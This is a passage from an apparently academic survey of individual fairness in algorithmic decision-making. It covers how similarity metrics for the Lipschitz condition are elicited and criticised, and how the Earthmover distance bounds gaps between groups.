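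This method corrects for the experts' random mistakes but not for prejudice they share. If all the experts underrate the same people, the algorithm will converge on a metric that underrates them too. The scale of the distances in this model also depends on how often the experts make mistakes, so a more careful panel produces larger distances and therefore a looser Lipschitz condition. Someone still has to decide how much difference in treatment one unit of distance should allow.

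### What studies have asked people

Shah studied two kinds of judgement with data from COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The first is about which people count as similar, and the second is about how large a gap between two people's scores is acceptable. The second judgement gives a fixed limit on the gap for a similar pair. The Lipschitz condition also requires this limit to grow in proportion to distance, which Shah treats as an additional assumption.

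A widely used version of the COMPAS data covers about 7,200 people, who form 26 million pairs, so any panel has to leave nearly all the distances to a statistical model. Shah also points out that if rules compare people only within their own community, a classifier could follow them and still give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1.

It also matters whom researchers ask. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) reports a study that used COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, but the tool had not affected the participants. The paper therefore warns against drawing policy conclusions from the results and suggests inmates as an example of more relevant participants. If the metric is supposed to express what society agrees on, volunteers recruited for convenience are a poor source for it.

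People may not have a similarity metric in mind at all. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, had to assume that people's judgements encode one before trying to learn it. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) assumes instead that experts can hardly say how similar two people are but can say who is equally deserving. It links equally deserving people in a "fairness graph" and needs judgements for only a small sample. The graph can require similar treatment for two people, but it can't specify a distance between them, such as 0.1 or 0.3.

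Another approach is to test a proposed metric. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment with pairs of defendants who are very similar according to the metric but received very different risk scores. Crowdworkers see only the features the metric uses and judge whether the different scores are fair. An answer of "unfair" supports the metric, while "fair" means the metric probably omits a relevant feature or includes an irrelevant one. Regulators could use such a test to reject a bad metric without asking anyone to specify the distance between two people.

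### Would an objective metric make the score superfluous?

Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, think the framework should do without a separate metric. They argue that a lender with an objective metric could use it to select people directly, which would make scoring applicants "quite superfluous". But nobody has such a metric, so the lender will use the scores it already has. Dwork and colleagues give creditworthiness as an example of a metric, and a credit score such as FICO is what Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann call a raw score, a score before any correction for fairness. On this view, the metric and the raw score are in practice the same and have the same bias.

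Dwork and colleagues had already written that a metric need not determine a classifier, since vendors with opposite preferences can share a metric. How well this answers the superfluity objection depends on the metric, and the objection is nearly right when the metric has only one dimension. The three applicants in the previous section were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 apart, so they fit on a line in the order a, b, c. The distances don't show which end of the line has the better credit, but a lender who knew that could reconstruct all three scores up to a constant.

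Some metrics can't be derived from a score. Suppose three people are each 0.5 from the other two, because one has a high income, one has a long repayment record and one has large savings. No score can reproduce these distances, because among any three numbers the largest gap equals the sum of the other two. Different lenders could rank the three people in any order, and the metric would only limit how far apart their chances of getting a loan could be. A lender would still need a score, or a loss function, to decide whom it prefers. The metric d assigns numbers to pairs of people and doesn't assess anyone alone. Zehlike and colleagues nevertheless describe it as an objective assessment of the candidates, and the phrase "ground truth" can be read that way.

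The practical half of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose a credit score underrates every member of S by 50 points, and the metric is the score gap divided by 100. A member of S who deserves a 700 gets 650, and an equally creditworthy member of T gets 700, so their distance is 0.5 when it should be 0. The rule that raises the chance of a loan from 0% at 650 to 100% at 750 gives the member of S no chance and the member of T a 50% chance. The Lipschitz condition allows this, so an auditor using the biased metric would certify the discrimination as fair.

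An arbiter who doesn't share the score's bias could put the two people at distance 0. Zehlike and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a metric that is less biased than the score and also works for thousands of applicants. Ilvento's learning step offers a way to extend the metric to thousands of people, but it assumes a fair-minded arbiter, so the doubt about bias remains.

Zehlike and colleagues' own alternative also uses a similarity metric, although they say it requires none. They measure individual fairness by comparing the gap between two people's corrected scores with the gap between their raw scores. The gap between raw scores is a similarity metric, and a biased one if the scores are biased. They compare people only within a group, which helps, since the same 50-point error for everyone in S leaves the distances inside S correct. They also accept that raw scores should be discarded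 if they no longer reflect reality.

### How recent methods supply or avoid the metric

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 supports the practical objection, because it computes similarity from the same kind of data that the predictions use. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, relax the pairwise comparison by comparing each person's prediction with a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions, giving closer neighbours more weight. If the Lipschitz condition holds for all neighbours, a person's prediction must be near this average.

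Matching the neighbours' average doesn't guarantee that similar people are treated similarly. Somebody with a 50% chance of a loan and two equally close neighbours with chances of 20% and 80% matches the average exactly, though both neighbours are treated very differently from them. A person with no neighbours also passes automatically, even though unusual applicants may need the protection most. On a standard set of income data with 46,447 people, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 73.7%, slightly above the 73.5% reached by an existing method that penalises differences between pairs. With both methods, about 18% of people had predictions more than half a percentage point from their neighbours' average. The method also still needs a metric to decide who counts as a neighbour.

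Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, assume that experts have judged the similarity of only some pairs of people. Their program trains a model to treat the two people in each similar pair alike, uses the result to guess which other pairs are similar, and repeats this with the enlarged list. It also adds some pairs at random, so that the list spreads to parts of the population the experts did not cover. On a network of academic co-authors, the total difference in how the model represented similar people fell by 91%, from 32,624 to 2,780, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.92 to 0.78.

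No experts took part in the experiment, however. Salganik and colleagues simulated the true similarities by comparing the features of the items in each network, then hid most of those similarities. The experiment shows that the program can recover a metric of that kind from a fraction of its values. Human judgements might not follow such a pattern, and the random additions would then require similar treatment for people whom no expert considered similar.

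Ding, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, examine audits that derive the tolerance, or permitted difference in predictions, from each model's own internal distances. A model that spreads people further apart internally gets a looser standard. On a database of intensive-care records, the average tolerance ranged from 0.275 for one method to 0.416 for another, so a difference of 0.35 would fail for the first and pass for the second. Ding and colleagues instead use one fixed tolerance for every model, which moved one method from last to first among seven on a second hospital database.

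A shared tolerance makes scores comparable between models, but it doesn't supply a similarity metric. Ding and colleagues leave the choice of reference to domain experts, and the value they fixed for the intensive-care records, 0.275, matches the average their own method produced. Their audit also draws each pair of patients at random and compares predictions for different tasks, such as one patient's risk of death and the other's length of stay. It doesn't check whether the patients are alike, so a model that gave everybody the same number would pass.

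*Metric-Fair Prompting* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models answering medical exam questions. A second model turns each question into a list of numbers, and the distance between lists serves as the metric. The language model then receives each question together with its nearest neighbour and an instruction to give similar cases similar scores. On 1,273 questions, accuracy rose to 84%, from 68% when the model was asked one question at a time. The gain could also come from seeing a related case, from the detailed instructions or from a second look at conflicting answers. The model is only instructed to be consistent, whereas the fairness linear program enforces consistency. The metric also compares exam questions, and two patients with nearly identical descriptions may need different treatment because of a single test result.

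## Whether treating similar people similarly is enough for fairness

The Lipschitz condition is a quantitative version of the old rule of treating like cases alike. *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022) traces the rule from precedents in Aristotle to the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who also stated the standard objection to it. In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart calls the rule central to justice but says that by itself it "must remain an empty form". People in any group are alike in some respects and different in others, so somebody first has to decide which respects matter. For example, courts rightly consider whether a murderer is insane and ignore whether he has red hair.

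Hart thinks the purpose of a law sometimes determines which similarities between people are relevant. Under a law for the relief of poverty, for example, people should be treated according to their need. In other cases the answer depends on a society's moral outlook. A society that believed some people were natural slaves could keep slavery and still claim to treat like cases alike, and Hart finds something of this view in Aristotle.

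Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, went further and called the rule superfluous. If everyone with a credit score of 700 has a right to a loan, two applicants with that score should both get one, and comparing them adds nothing. Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, quotes the core argument that statements about equality reduce to simpler statements about rights. Erwin Chemerinsky and Anthony D'Amato objected that equality has moral content of its own. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, answered that the emptiness is part of what equality means.

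The Lipschitz condition in Dwork et al. (2012) limits how differently a lender may treat two applicants. If the similarity metric d puts them 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points, so the moral content is in the metric. But neither applicant is entitled to any particular chance. The lender may give them 90% and 80%, or 10% and 0%. It can therefore treat both of them badly and still comply. What one applicant can demand depends on what the other gets, so the condition can't be expressed as separate rights for each.

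### Treating everyone equally badly

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) objects to defining fairness as similar treatment. Under that definition, no decision that treats similar people similarly could be unfair, but Fleisher gives two counterexamples. In Universal Rejection, a college admissions system recommends refusing every applicant. In High Risk, the makers of a tool that predicts reoffending add the same large amount to everybody's score. Two defendants at 30% and 35% might move to 60% and 65%, with the same gap between them. Both systems treat similar people similarly, but the people they assess can reasonably complain of unfairness.

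One reply is that these people suffer a wrong other than unfairness. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, hold that fairness always involves a comparison. If a rejected applicant later graduates with distinction elsewhere, that may show only that the first university made a mistake. The applicant has a better case for unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades. On this view, Universal Rejection is a large-scale mistake but isn't unfair.

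Fleisher is not persuaded, because on many accounts treating people in a way that nobody can justify to them is already unfair. Hart also used "unjust" in this wider sense. A legal system in which nobody could get damages for deliberate injury would be unjust, even if it treated everyone alike.

A better defence is that the condition is a constraint, not a definition of fairness. In the framework of Dwork and colleagues, the classifier also has to minimise the vendor's loss, and a college that needs students won't reject every applicant. Räz adds that Universal Rejection puts no group at a disadvantage relative to another, so it isn't necessarily discrimination. The argument from the vendor's loss is weaker for High Risk, because minimising loss won't protect defendants if the makers of the tool lose nothing by overestimating risk.

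A fair decision that treats similar people differently would refute the similar-treatment condition as a constraint. Fleisher reports a possible example from the philosophers Johnson and Jordan, the minimum driving age. Someone one day too young cannot get a licence, while someone a day older can, though they hardly differ. Most people accept this because a clear rule is easy to apply, which suggests that the condition needs exceptions even as a constraint.

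### Arbiters who share a bias

Fleisher's second objection is that a metric learned from human arbiters can reproduce their biases. Collecting more answers reduces random errors but not a bias that the arbiters share. Ilvento's method requires an arbiter without explicit biases, but Fleisher cites decades of psychological research on biases that people don't know they have. Researchers dispute how far such biases are unconscious. Fleisher answers that a bias people hide would do the same damage to the metric.

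Fleisher acknowledges that moral philosophy also depends on fallible human judgements, and philosophers respond by testing their intuitions against principles and theories. The most practical test for a metric is probably to look at group outcomes as well. A biased distance is hard to spot in a single pair, but repeated across the protected group S it can produce a visible gap in acceptance rates. A gap can have other causes, so it is a reason to inspect the metric but doesn't prove it wrong.

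### Moral judgements inside the metric

Fleisher's third objection is a version of the emptiness charge, illustrated with two invented universities. The first trains its admissions system on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The system learns the same preference, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and these applicants have less access to preparation. Its metric might treat a black applicant with 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400.

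Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric that takes race into account. Fleisher considers the first unfair and the second fair, or at least less unfair, but the idea of similarity doesn't distinguish them. Hart's appeal to purpose doesn't either, since both universities want students who will succeed. The argument is that applying the condition requires a metric, and building a metric requires deciding which differences it is fair to count, so defining fairness by the condition is circular.

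Räz proves that some metrics make the condition empty. Suppose a metric puts any two different people at distance 1 because everyone's DNA is unique. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so every classifier passes, including one that rejects all of S. At the other extreme, if a metric puts everyone at distance 0, the vendor must give everyone the same chances. No sensible regulator would choose either metric, but a metric moves closer to the first extreme as it gives more weight to features that distinguish individuals.

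Dwork and colleagues can concede most of this, since they always expected society to supply the metric. Fleisher also finds it promising to treat the metric as a way of collecting moral judgements, which the condition then applies. The condition is useful in this role, though it doesn't define fairness. It can even limit how differently two people are treated when nobody has compared them, if a panel has compared each of them with the same third person.

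### Values without a common scale

Fleisher's last objection is that no accurate metric exists for some tasks. It relies on an idea from the philosophy of choice called insensitivity to sweetening. Suppose Adele can't decide between a job at a charity and a post as an assistant professor. Someone then offers her $20 to take the academic post. If the two jobs had been exactly equal in value, the $20 should decide the matter, but it seems reasonable for Adele to remain undecided. So the jobs weren't equal, and neither was better than the other. We can't represent this by giving each option a single number, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

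Fleisher's admissions case has the same structure. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget volunteered for charity and Claire won science competitions, and the committee can't choose between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still can't choose. Let A be an ideal applicant, B Bridget, C Claire with 1300 and C+ Claire with 1320. Fleisher reasons as follows:

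1. The committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire, so they are equally far from the ideal: d(A, B) = d(A, C).
2. The extra 20 points don't change this, so d(A, B) = d(A, C+).
3. Claire's application has clearly improved, so d(A, C+) < d(A, C).

The first two steps imply that d(A, C+) = d(A, C), which contradicts the third.

The argument is weak where it moves from "can't choose" to "equally far", because Adele's case was supposed to show that being unable to choose between two options doesn't make them equal. A similarity metric also doesn't have to rank anyone. The college could set the distance between Bridget and each version of Claire at 0.1, and the distance between the two versions at 0.01. These distances are consistent with one another, and they limit how differently the college may treat Bridget and Claire without implying that either is better.

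Fleisher's argument leaves open why the distance should be 0.1 and not 0.3. If the values have no common scale, there may be no right answer. A cautious regulator could take the lowest figure that reasonable people would defend, since a classifier that satisfies the condition at 0.1 also satisfies it at 0.3. The college would have less freedom to distinguish between applicants, but the applicants would keep their protection. Fleisher suggests replacing the numbers with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom. This avoids false precision but puts weaker limits on treatment, because a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are.

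### Gerrymandering the scores

Räz shows that individual fairness can be gerrymandered even when everybody accepts the metric. Gerrymandering a fairness measure here means changing people's scores so that they still satisfy the measure but one group does worse by another measure. The proof starts with scores that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Any change that never widens the gap between two people's scores preserves the condition, so a manipulator can look for one that hurts one group more than the other.

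Räz analyses two such changes. In the example below, the range from 0.5 to 0.7 contains two members of S and nobody from the remainder T. A local contraction sets every score in this range to 0.5 and lowers every score above the range by 0.2. A folding map reflects the scores in the range around 0.5, so that 0.65 becomes 0.35, and lowers every score above the range by 0.4.

| Applicants | Original score | After contraction | After folding |
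|---|---|---|---|
| One member of S | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| One member of S | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Two members of S | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Two members of T | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two members of T | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average of S | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Average of T | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

No two scores move further apart in either case. Both groups start with the same average score, which is how Räz measures statistical parity here, but S's average is 0.05 below T's after the contraction and 0.10 below it after the folding. The folding also gives the weakest member of S the group's highest score. A lender that then chose the top-ranked member of S would be choosing the worst risk in the group, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy. If the lender accepted everyone with a score of at least 0.5, all four members of S would pass before the folding and none after it, while the same two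 members of T would pass both times.

This kind of manipulation lowers scores in T as well, makes the scores less accurate, and works only if the groups have different distributions to begin with, so a vendor that wants good borrowers would have little reason to fold its scores. The contraction is more worrying because a lender can cause it without any ill will by sorting scores into a few risk bands. It never reverses the order of two people, so checking the rankings would not reveal it, but comparing group averages would. Räz therefore recommends combining individual fairness with group measures and, where order matters, requiring the classifier to preserve it.

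In an earlier version of the paper, Räz also proposed an ideal called Leibniz fairness, which sets the right probabilities for each person based on everything relevant. This leaves nothing to manipulate, but each new applicant could require reconsidering all the others.

### Comparing groups instead of individuals

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that there is no good way to find a metric. One option is to use a machine learning program to find which features predict the outcome, and count people as similar if they share those features. But that program is itself a predictive algorithm and could be unfair. Testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on without end. If some other test is good enough for this program, it is unclear why the algorithm being audited needs the Lipschitz condition. Without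 any test, the auditor has to assume the program is fair.

Several programs can also be equally accurate while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. These programs would produce different metrics, with no principled way to choose among them. Dwork and colleagues suggested considering how people want to be compared. Eva replies that someone from a minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that can't detect racial bias, and that this choice wouldn't make the algorithm fair.

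Eva's alternative, base rate tracking, compares groups. A group's base rate is the proportion of its members who have the trait that the algorithm predicts. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 10% of S and 8% of T would default on a loan, the average predicted risk should be 2 percentage points higher for S. The requirement that the gap be no larger than this prevents the scores from exaggerating the difference between the groups, and it is the group version of the Lipschitz condition. Base rate tracking also prevents the scores from understating the difference. If women reoffend much less often than men, for example, a tool that gives both the same average score is unfair to women. This corresponds to Hart's point that justice also requires treating different cases differently, which the Lipschitz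 condition does not require.

Eva compares the Lipschitz condition and base rate tracking on the six discriminatory practices that Dwork and colleagues listed. They do about equally well on the first four, which are open discrimination, discrimination through redundant encodings, redlining and its generalised form. The Lipschitz condition detects these if the metric treats members of S and T as similar, and base rate tracking detects them if the groups have similar base rates, but neither does so reliably otherwise.

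The Lipschitz condition handles the other two cases, the self-fulfilling prophecy and reverse tokenism, better than base rate tracking. If a lender swaps the scores of a reliable and an unreliable applicant from S, the group's average stays the same, so base rate tracking does not detect the swap. Eva answers that the Lipschitz condition can detect it only with a suitable metric, which nobody has, and that other group measures, such as equal error rates, would reveal swaps on a large scale. This answer is fair for the self-fulfilling prophecy but weaker for reverse tokenism, where the bank may need to reject only one excellent customer out of 900. Eva also notes that, except in trivial cases, base rate tracking conflicts with requiring equal false positive and equal false negative rates, which limits the choice of additional measures.

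Base rate tracking also depends on the data used to estimate the base rates. In the lender's records from the earlier example of the self-fulfilling prophecy, every borrower from S defaulted and none from T did, although the two groups were equally reliable. Applied to those records, base rate tracking would require the groups' average risk scores to differ by 100 points. Eva reasonably treats biased data as a separate problem from biased predictions, but a defender of the Lipschitz condition could also treat a biased metric as a separate problem.

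### Evidence of who was harmed

Ben-David and colleagues ask what evidence one person would need to prove unfair treatment. They answer that the person needs a finite number of people and decisions that together prove a violation, regardless of who else applied. For the Lipschitz condition, two people are enough. If a and b are 0.1 apart and have chances of 100% and 0%, they violate the condition regardless of the other applicants.

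Unequal acceptance rates among some applicants don't prove that a lender violates statistical parity, because data on more applicants can make the rates equal. Suppose a lender accepts 1 of 10 applicants from group S and 2 of 10 from group T. If it turns out that another 10 people from S applied and the lender accepted 3 of them, both rates are 20%. For Ben-David and colleagues, this distinguishes group fairness from individual fairness, where more data can't remove a violation.

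They also require the evidence to have a direction, so that it identifies who was harmed. A violation of the Lipschitz condition shows only that a and b are treated too differently. Adding an order of preference over outcomes solves this problem. If everyone prefers a loan to a refusal, the person with the lower chance of a loan has the complaint.

Defined this way, individual fairness doesn't have to use a metric. Ben-David and colleagues propose, as one alternative, a convexity requirement, under which anyone whose features lie between those of accepted people must also be accepted. If a bank looks only at credit scores, and accepts applicants with 780 and 800 but refuses one with 790, these three decisions prove a violation without anyone having to measure how similar the applicants are. With m features, the proof needs at most m + 2 people. The convexity requirement also detects the reverse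 tokenism that base rate tracking misses.

Evidence of this kind can also reveal patterns across groups. Suppose ten very similar people apply for a loan, five from S and five from T, and the lender accepts only one, who belongs to T. Each of the other nine can complain that a similar person was treated better. All five applicants from S therefore have a complaint, compared with four of the five from T, and each complaint belongs to an identifiable person. Without the assumption that acceptance is better than refusal, the successful applicant would have as much basis for complaint as the people refused, so the evidence couldn't show which group the lender had harmed.

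However, the evidence doesn't determine the remedy. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the lender could remove every complaint by refusing the tenth applicant too. That would leave one person worse off and nobody better off, which is Universal Rejection on a small scale.

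## When similar treatment also gives equal group outcomes

The Lipschitz condition can keep group outcomes close together even though it doesn't refer to groups. If S and T are spread over the population in the same way, a classifier that treats similar people similarly cannot favour either group. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) observe in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that researchers have mostly studied individual and group fairness separately. Dwork and colleagues connected the two with a theorem about the largest gap in group outcomes that the condition allows.

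### The largest possible gap

Write p_x for the chance of acceptance that the classifier M gives to person x. The expected acceptance rate of a group is the average of these chances over its members. Dwork and colleagues define the bias between S and T as

bias(S, T) = max [ (average of p_x over S) − (average of p_y over T) ],

where the maximum runs over every classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The order of the groups doesn't matter, because swapping acceptance and refusal reverses the gap without breaking the condition. If the bias is 0.05, no vendor can make the expected acceptance rates differ by more than 5 percentage points, whatever its loss function.

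The definition uses two outcomes, but the limit also holds for more. Suppose 20% of S see a gold card, 30% a standard card and 50% a basic card, while 40% of T see the gold card, 30% the standard and 30% the basic. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.2. Merging the gold and standard cards into one outcome leaves a gap of 20 points on the basic card, which is also 0.2. Merging outcomes is a form of post-processing, so the merged classifier still satisfies the condition, and its gap can't exceed the bias.

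### Earthmover distance

The Earthmover distance between S and T is the least total work needed to take earth divided equally among the members of S and divide it equally among the members of T. The work of moving a share of the earth from x to y is that share multiplied by d(x, y). If S has 100 people and T has 900, each member of S starts with 1/100 of the earth and each member of T must receive 1/900, so the earth from one member of S is enough for nine members of T.

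As a linear program, with h(x, y) for the share that goes from x to y, the problem is to

minimise Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y) over all pairs x, y

subject to Σ_y h(x, y) = S(x) for every x,

Σ_x h(x, y) = T(y) for every y,

and h(x, y) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Here S(x) is the share that x holds at the start, and T(y) is the share that y must hold at the end.

Two groups can be far apart even if everyone in each has an exact counterpart in the other. Suppose 90% of S and 10% of T have poor credit, everyone else has good credit, and the distance between a customer with poor credit and one with good credit is 1. Turning S's distribution into T's then requires moving 80% of the probability mass a distance of 1, so the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.8.

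### Why the distance limits the gap

Dwork and colleagues prove that, for total variation distance, the bias is at most the Earthmover distance when d obeys the triangle inequality. If, in addition, no two people are more than 1 apart, the bias equals the Earthmover distance.

The upper bound has a short proof. Any transport plan h pairs members of S with members of T, giving each pair a weight, and probability theorists call such a pairing a coupling. The gap between the groups is a weighted average of the gaps between paired people:

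(average of p_x over S) − (average of p_y over T) = Σ h(x, y) · (p_x − p_y) ≤ Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y).

The equality holds because the weights for each person add up to that person's share of the group. The inequality follows from applying the Lipschitz condition to each pair. This argument doesn't require the triangle inequality, and it works for every plan, including the one that minimizes the weighted average distance between pairs. That minimum is the Earthmover distance.

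Linear programming duality shows that some classifier reaches the limit, which the coupling argument alone doesn't show. Finding the bias is also a linear program, with the chances of acceptance as its unknowns. When distances don't exceed 1, its dual is equivalent to the Earthmover program. A linear program has the same optimal value as its dual, so some classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition then produces a gap exactly as large as the Earthmover distance.

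This is a case of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which *Case Studies in Generalized Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality* (Wild, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) explains in terms of prices. Suppose a commodity has a price at every location, and the prices at two locations never differ by more than the cost of transport between them. Nobody can then profit by buying in one place, paying for transport and selling in another. The most a trader could offer a haulier for the whole job is the average price where the goods are needed minus the average price where they start. Duality means that when the prices are chosen to make this offer as large as possible, it equals the haulier's lowest cost. In the fairness problem, the chances of acceptance correspond to the prices.

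The theorem requires that no distance exceed 1 so that the prices can serve as probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to every price leaves the gap unchanged, so the lowest price can always be set to 0. The highest is then at most 1.

When some distances exceed 1, the Earthmover distance can be too high to be useful. Suppose the members of S are at 0 and 10 on a line and those of T are at 3 and 10.1. The Earthmover distance is 1.55, but no gap between acceptance rates can exceed 1. Counting every distance above 1 as 1 lowers the Earthmover distance to 0.55, and the theorem then gives the bias exactly. This doesn't change which classifiers are allowed, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) instead divides all distances by a number large enough to bring them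 below 1, which makes the fairness condition stricter for everyone. The paper also extends the theorem to continuous distributions with bounded range.

The equality between the bias and the Earthmover distance also depends on the triangle inequality. In the earlier example of three applicants, the gap between a and c still could not exceed 0.7 after d(a, c) was raised to 0.9. If S contained only a and T contained only c, the Earthmover distance would be 0.9, which is more than the bias.

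### Four people on one scale

Suppose each person has a position on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the difference between two positions. The members of S are at 0.1 and 0.3, and the members of T are at 0.5 and 0.7. Moving the earth from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 0.3 to 0.7 gives an earthmover distance of 0.4, since all of it travels 0.4.

Suppose the lender accepts each person with a probability equal to their position. Any two people's chances then differ by exactly the distance between them, so the Lipschitz condition holds. The expected acceptance rate is 20% in S and 60% in T, a gap of 0.4. The plan shows that the Earthmover distance is at most 0.4, and the classifier shows that it is at least 0.4. *Functional Analysis* (2021) gives matching bounds like these as a general way to recognise an optimal plan. The optimal plan needn't be unique. Moving the earth from 0.1 to 0.7 and from 0.3 to 0.5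 also gives an average distance of 0.4, because everything still moves in the same direction.

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* shows that, on a single scale like this, the Earthmover distance is also the gap in acceptance rates averaged over all possible cut-offs. A cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5 accepts everyone in T and nobody in S, which is a gap of 100 points. The gap is 50 points for cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.5 and 0.7, and zero for all others. The average gap is therefore 40 points.

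This matters if the lender makes one random draw for everybody, the method Wu and colleagues examined. Each person's chance of acceptance still equals their position, so the theorem applies, but it limits only the average gap over many draws. In one draw out of five, the lender accepts all of T and none of S.

### A large distance permits a gap but doesn't force one

The bias is the gap under the worst classifier that the condition allows. The same lender could give all four people a 50% chance, and the gap would be zero. A lender looking for customers with poor credit could use chances of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, which favours S by 40 points. Both classifiers satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The actual gap depends on the vendor's loss function, which the theorem doesn't use.

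Very different groups can have nearly equal outcomes if the classifier gives little weight to the features on which they differ. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* gives an example with two features. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose the groups' averages differ by 100 units on the first feature, while the second has the same distribution in both groups. If the score is the second feature plus one ten-thousandth of the first, the groups' average scores differ by only 0.01. That gap would stay the same if the groups differed more on the first feature and its weight were reduced in proportion.

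A small distance is much more informative, because it limits every vendor, including a hostile one. A regulator can calculate it before any vendor states its preferences. For 100 people in S and 900 in T, the transport program has 90,000 unknown shares. The dual program has only 1,000 unknowns, one per person, but it keeps the constraints on every pair (*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, 2025).

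The theorem applies to any two sets of people, so it also helps prevent subset targeting. In the earlier example, a company refused everyone with AIDS while keeping equal acceptance rates for people with and without HIV. Suppose the metric compares applicants only by credit score, and the 20 people with AIDS have the same distribution of scores as everyone else. The Earthmover distance between the two groups is then 0, so every classifier that meets the condition must accept both at the same expected rate. Dwork and colleagues note that a metric can similarly protect people against redlining if its distances ignore the redundant encoding.

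This result depends on an accurate metric, though. If the metric comes from the earlier credit score that underrates everyone in S by 50 points, two equally creditworthy groups have an Earthmover distance of 0.5 instead of 0. If all the scores also lie within 100 points of one another, the condition allows a gap of 50 percentage points between them. If the distance is large for a legitimate reason, parity has to come from a separate requirement, which Dwork and colleagues meet by mapping S onto T.

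### The relative metric and an open question

Total variation distance only weakly limits differences in rare outcomes, for groups as well as for individuals. If everyone in S is 0.01 from everyone in T, a lender can accept 1% of T and nobody from S. A rare outcome can also reveal a lot about which group someone belongs to. If the groups are equally large, and 2% of S and 1% of T see an advertisement, two thirds of the people who see it belong to S and one third to T. Dwork and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that if two groups' outcomes differ by at most 0.01, then for someone with a given outcome, the probabilities of belonging to S and to T also differ by at most 0.01.

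The relative ℓ∞ metric gives better protection here because it limits ratios. It is also the stricter of the two metrics, so the bias under it is still at most the Earthmover distance, as Dwork and colleagues prove. But the bound is no longer exact, and they left open whether a tight characterisation exists.

The example of the four people shows how loose the bound can be. Under the relative metric, the classifier with the largest gap between the groups gives them chances of about 37%, 45%, 55% and 63%. The gap is 18.1 percentage points, less than half the Earthmover distance of 0.4. With one person in each group, 0.4 apart, the largest gap is 19.7 points. Since the largest gap differs between the two cases while the Earthmover distance stays the same, no formula based on that distance alone can give the largest gap exactly.

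Dwork and colleagues give the dual program for this case and explain why it is harder to interpret. It is still a flow problem, but each unit sent between two people at distance d counts as e^d units on arrival. The program also has a second flow and some extra variables, and they could not see how to remove either.

Research on privacy gives a partial answer. *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (Canonne, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) studies differentially private tests that use a dataset to decide which of two distributions produced it. Such a test classifies datasets and satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the relative metric. The paper shows that the largest gap such a test can achieve is within constant factors of the Earthmover distance with all distances capped at 1.

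Their method also works for people. It starts with the chances f that produce the largest gap under total variation and replaces each with (1 + f)/4. All the chances then lie between 25% and 50%, which keeps the ratios small enough to satisfy the relative metric, and a quarter of the gap remains. Using (1 + f)/3 also works and keeps a third of the gap. So the bias under the relative metric always lies between one third of the capped Earthmover distance and the whole of it. For the four people, it lies between 13.3 and 40 points. No exact characterisation appears to have been published, so the question is probably still open.

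The four-fifths rule compares two groups by the ratio of their rates, and the largest possible value of that ratio can be computed exactly. *Generalized bisimulation metrics* (Chatzikokolakis, Gebler and colleagues, 2014) shows how, as part of a method for comparing probabilistic programs in a way that suits differential privacy. It limits the ratio between the values at any two points and derives a linear program for the largest possible ratio between two averages. This condition covers only one outcome, whereas a classifier must also limit the ratios for refusal. Halving every chance of acceptance brings the refusal ratios within the limit and leaves the acceptance ratios unchanged, so the result applies to classifiers too.

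For the four people, the largest possible ratio of T's expected acceptance rate to S's is e^0.4, or about 1.49. Acceptance chances of 27%, 34%, 41% and 50% reach this ratio, giving expected rates of about 30% in S and 45% in T. The rate in S is 67% of the rate in T, which fails the four-fifths rule. If some transport plan moved no earth further than 0.22, every classifier that satisfies the condition under the relative metric would pass the rule, because e^0.22 is just under 1.25.

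## How the framework maps one group onto another

When the Earthmover distance between two groups, S and T, is large, anyone who wants equal outcomes has to require statistical parity separately and relax another requirement. Dwork and colleagues relax the requirement that similar people be treated similarly when one is in S and the other is in T, but keep it within each group. They call the result "fair affirmative action".

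### Two clusters of borrowers

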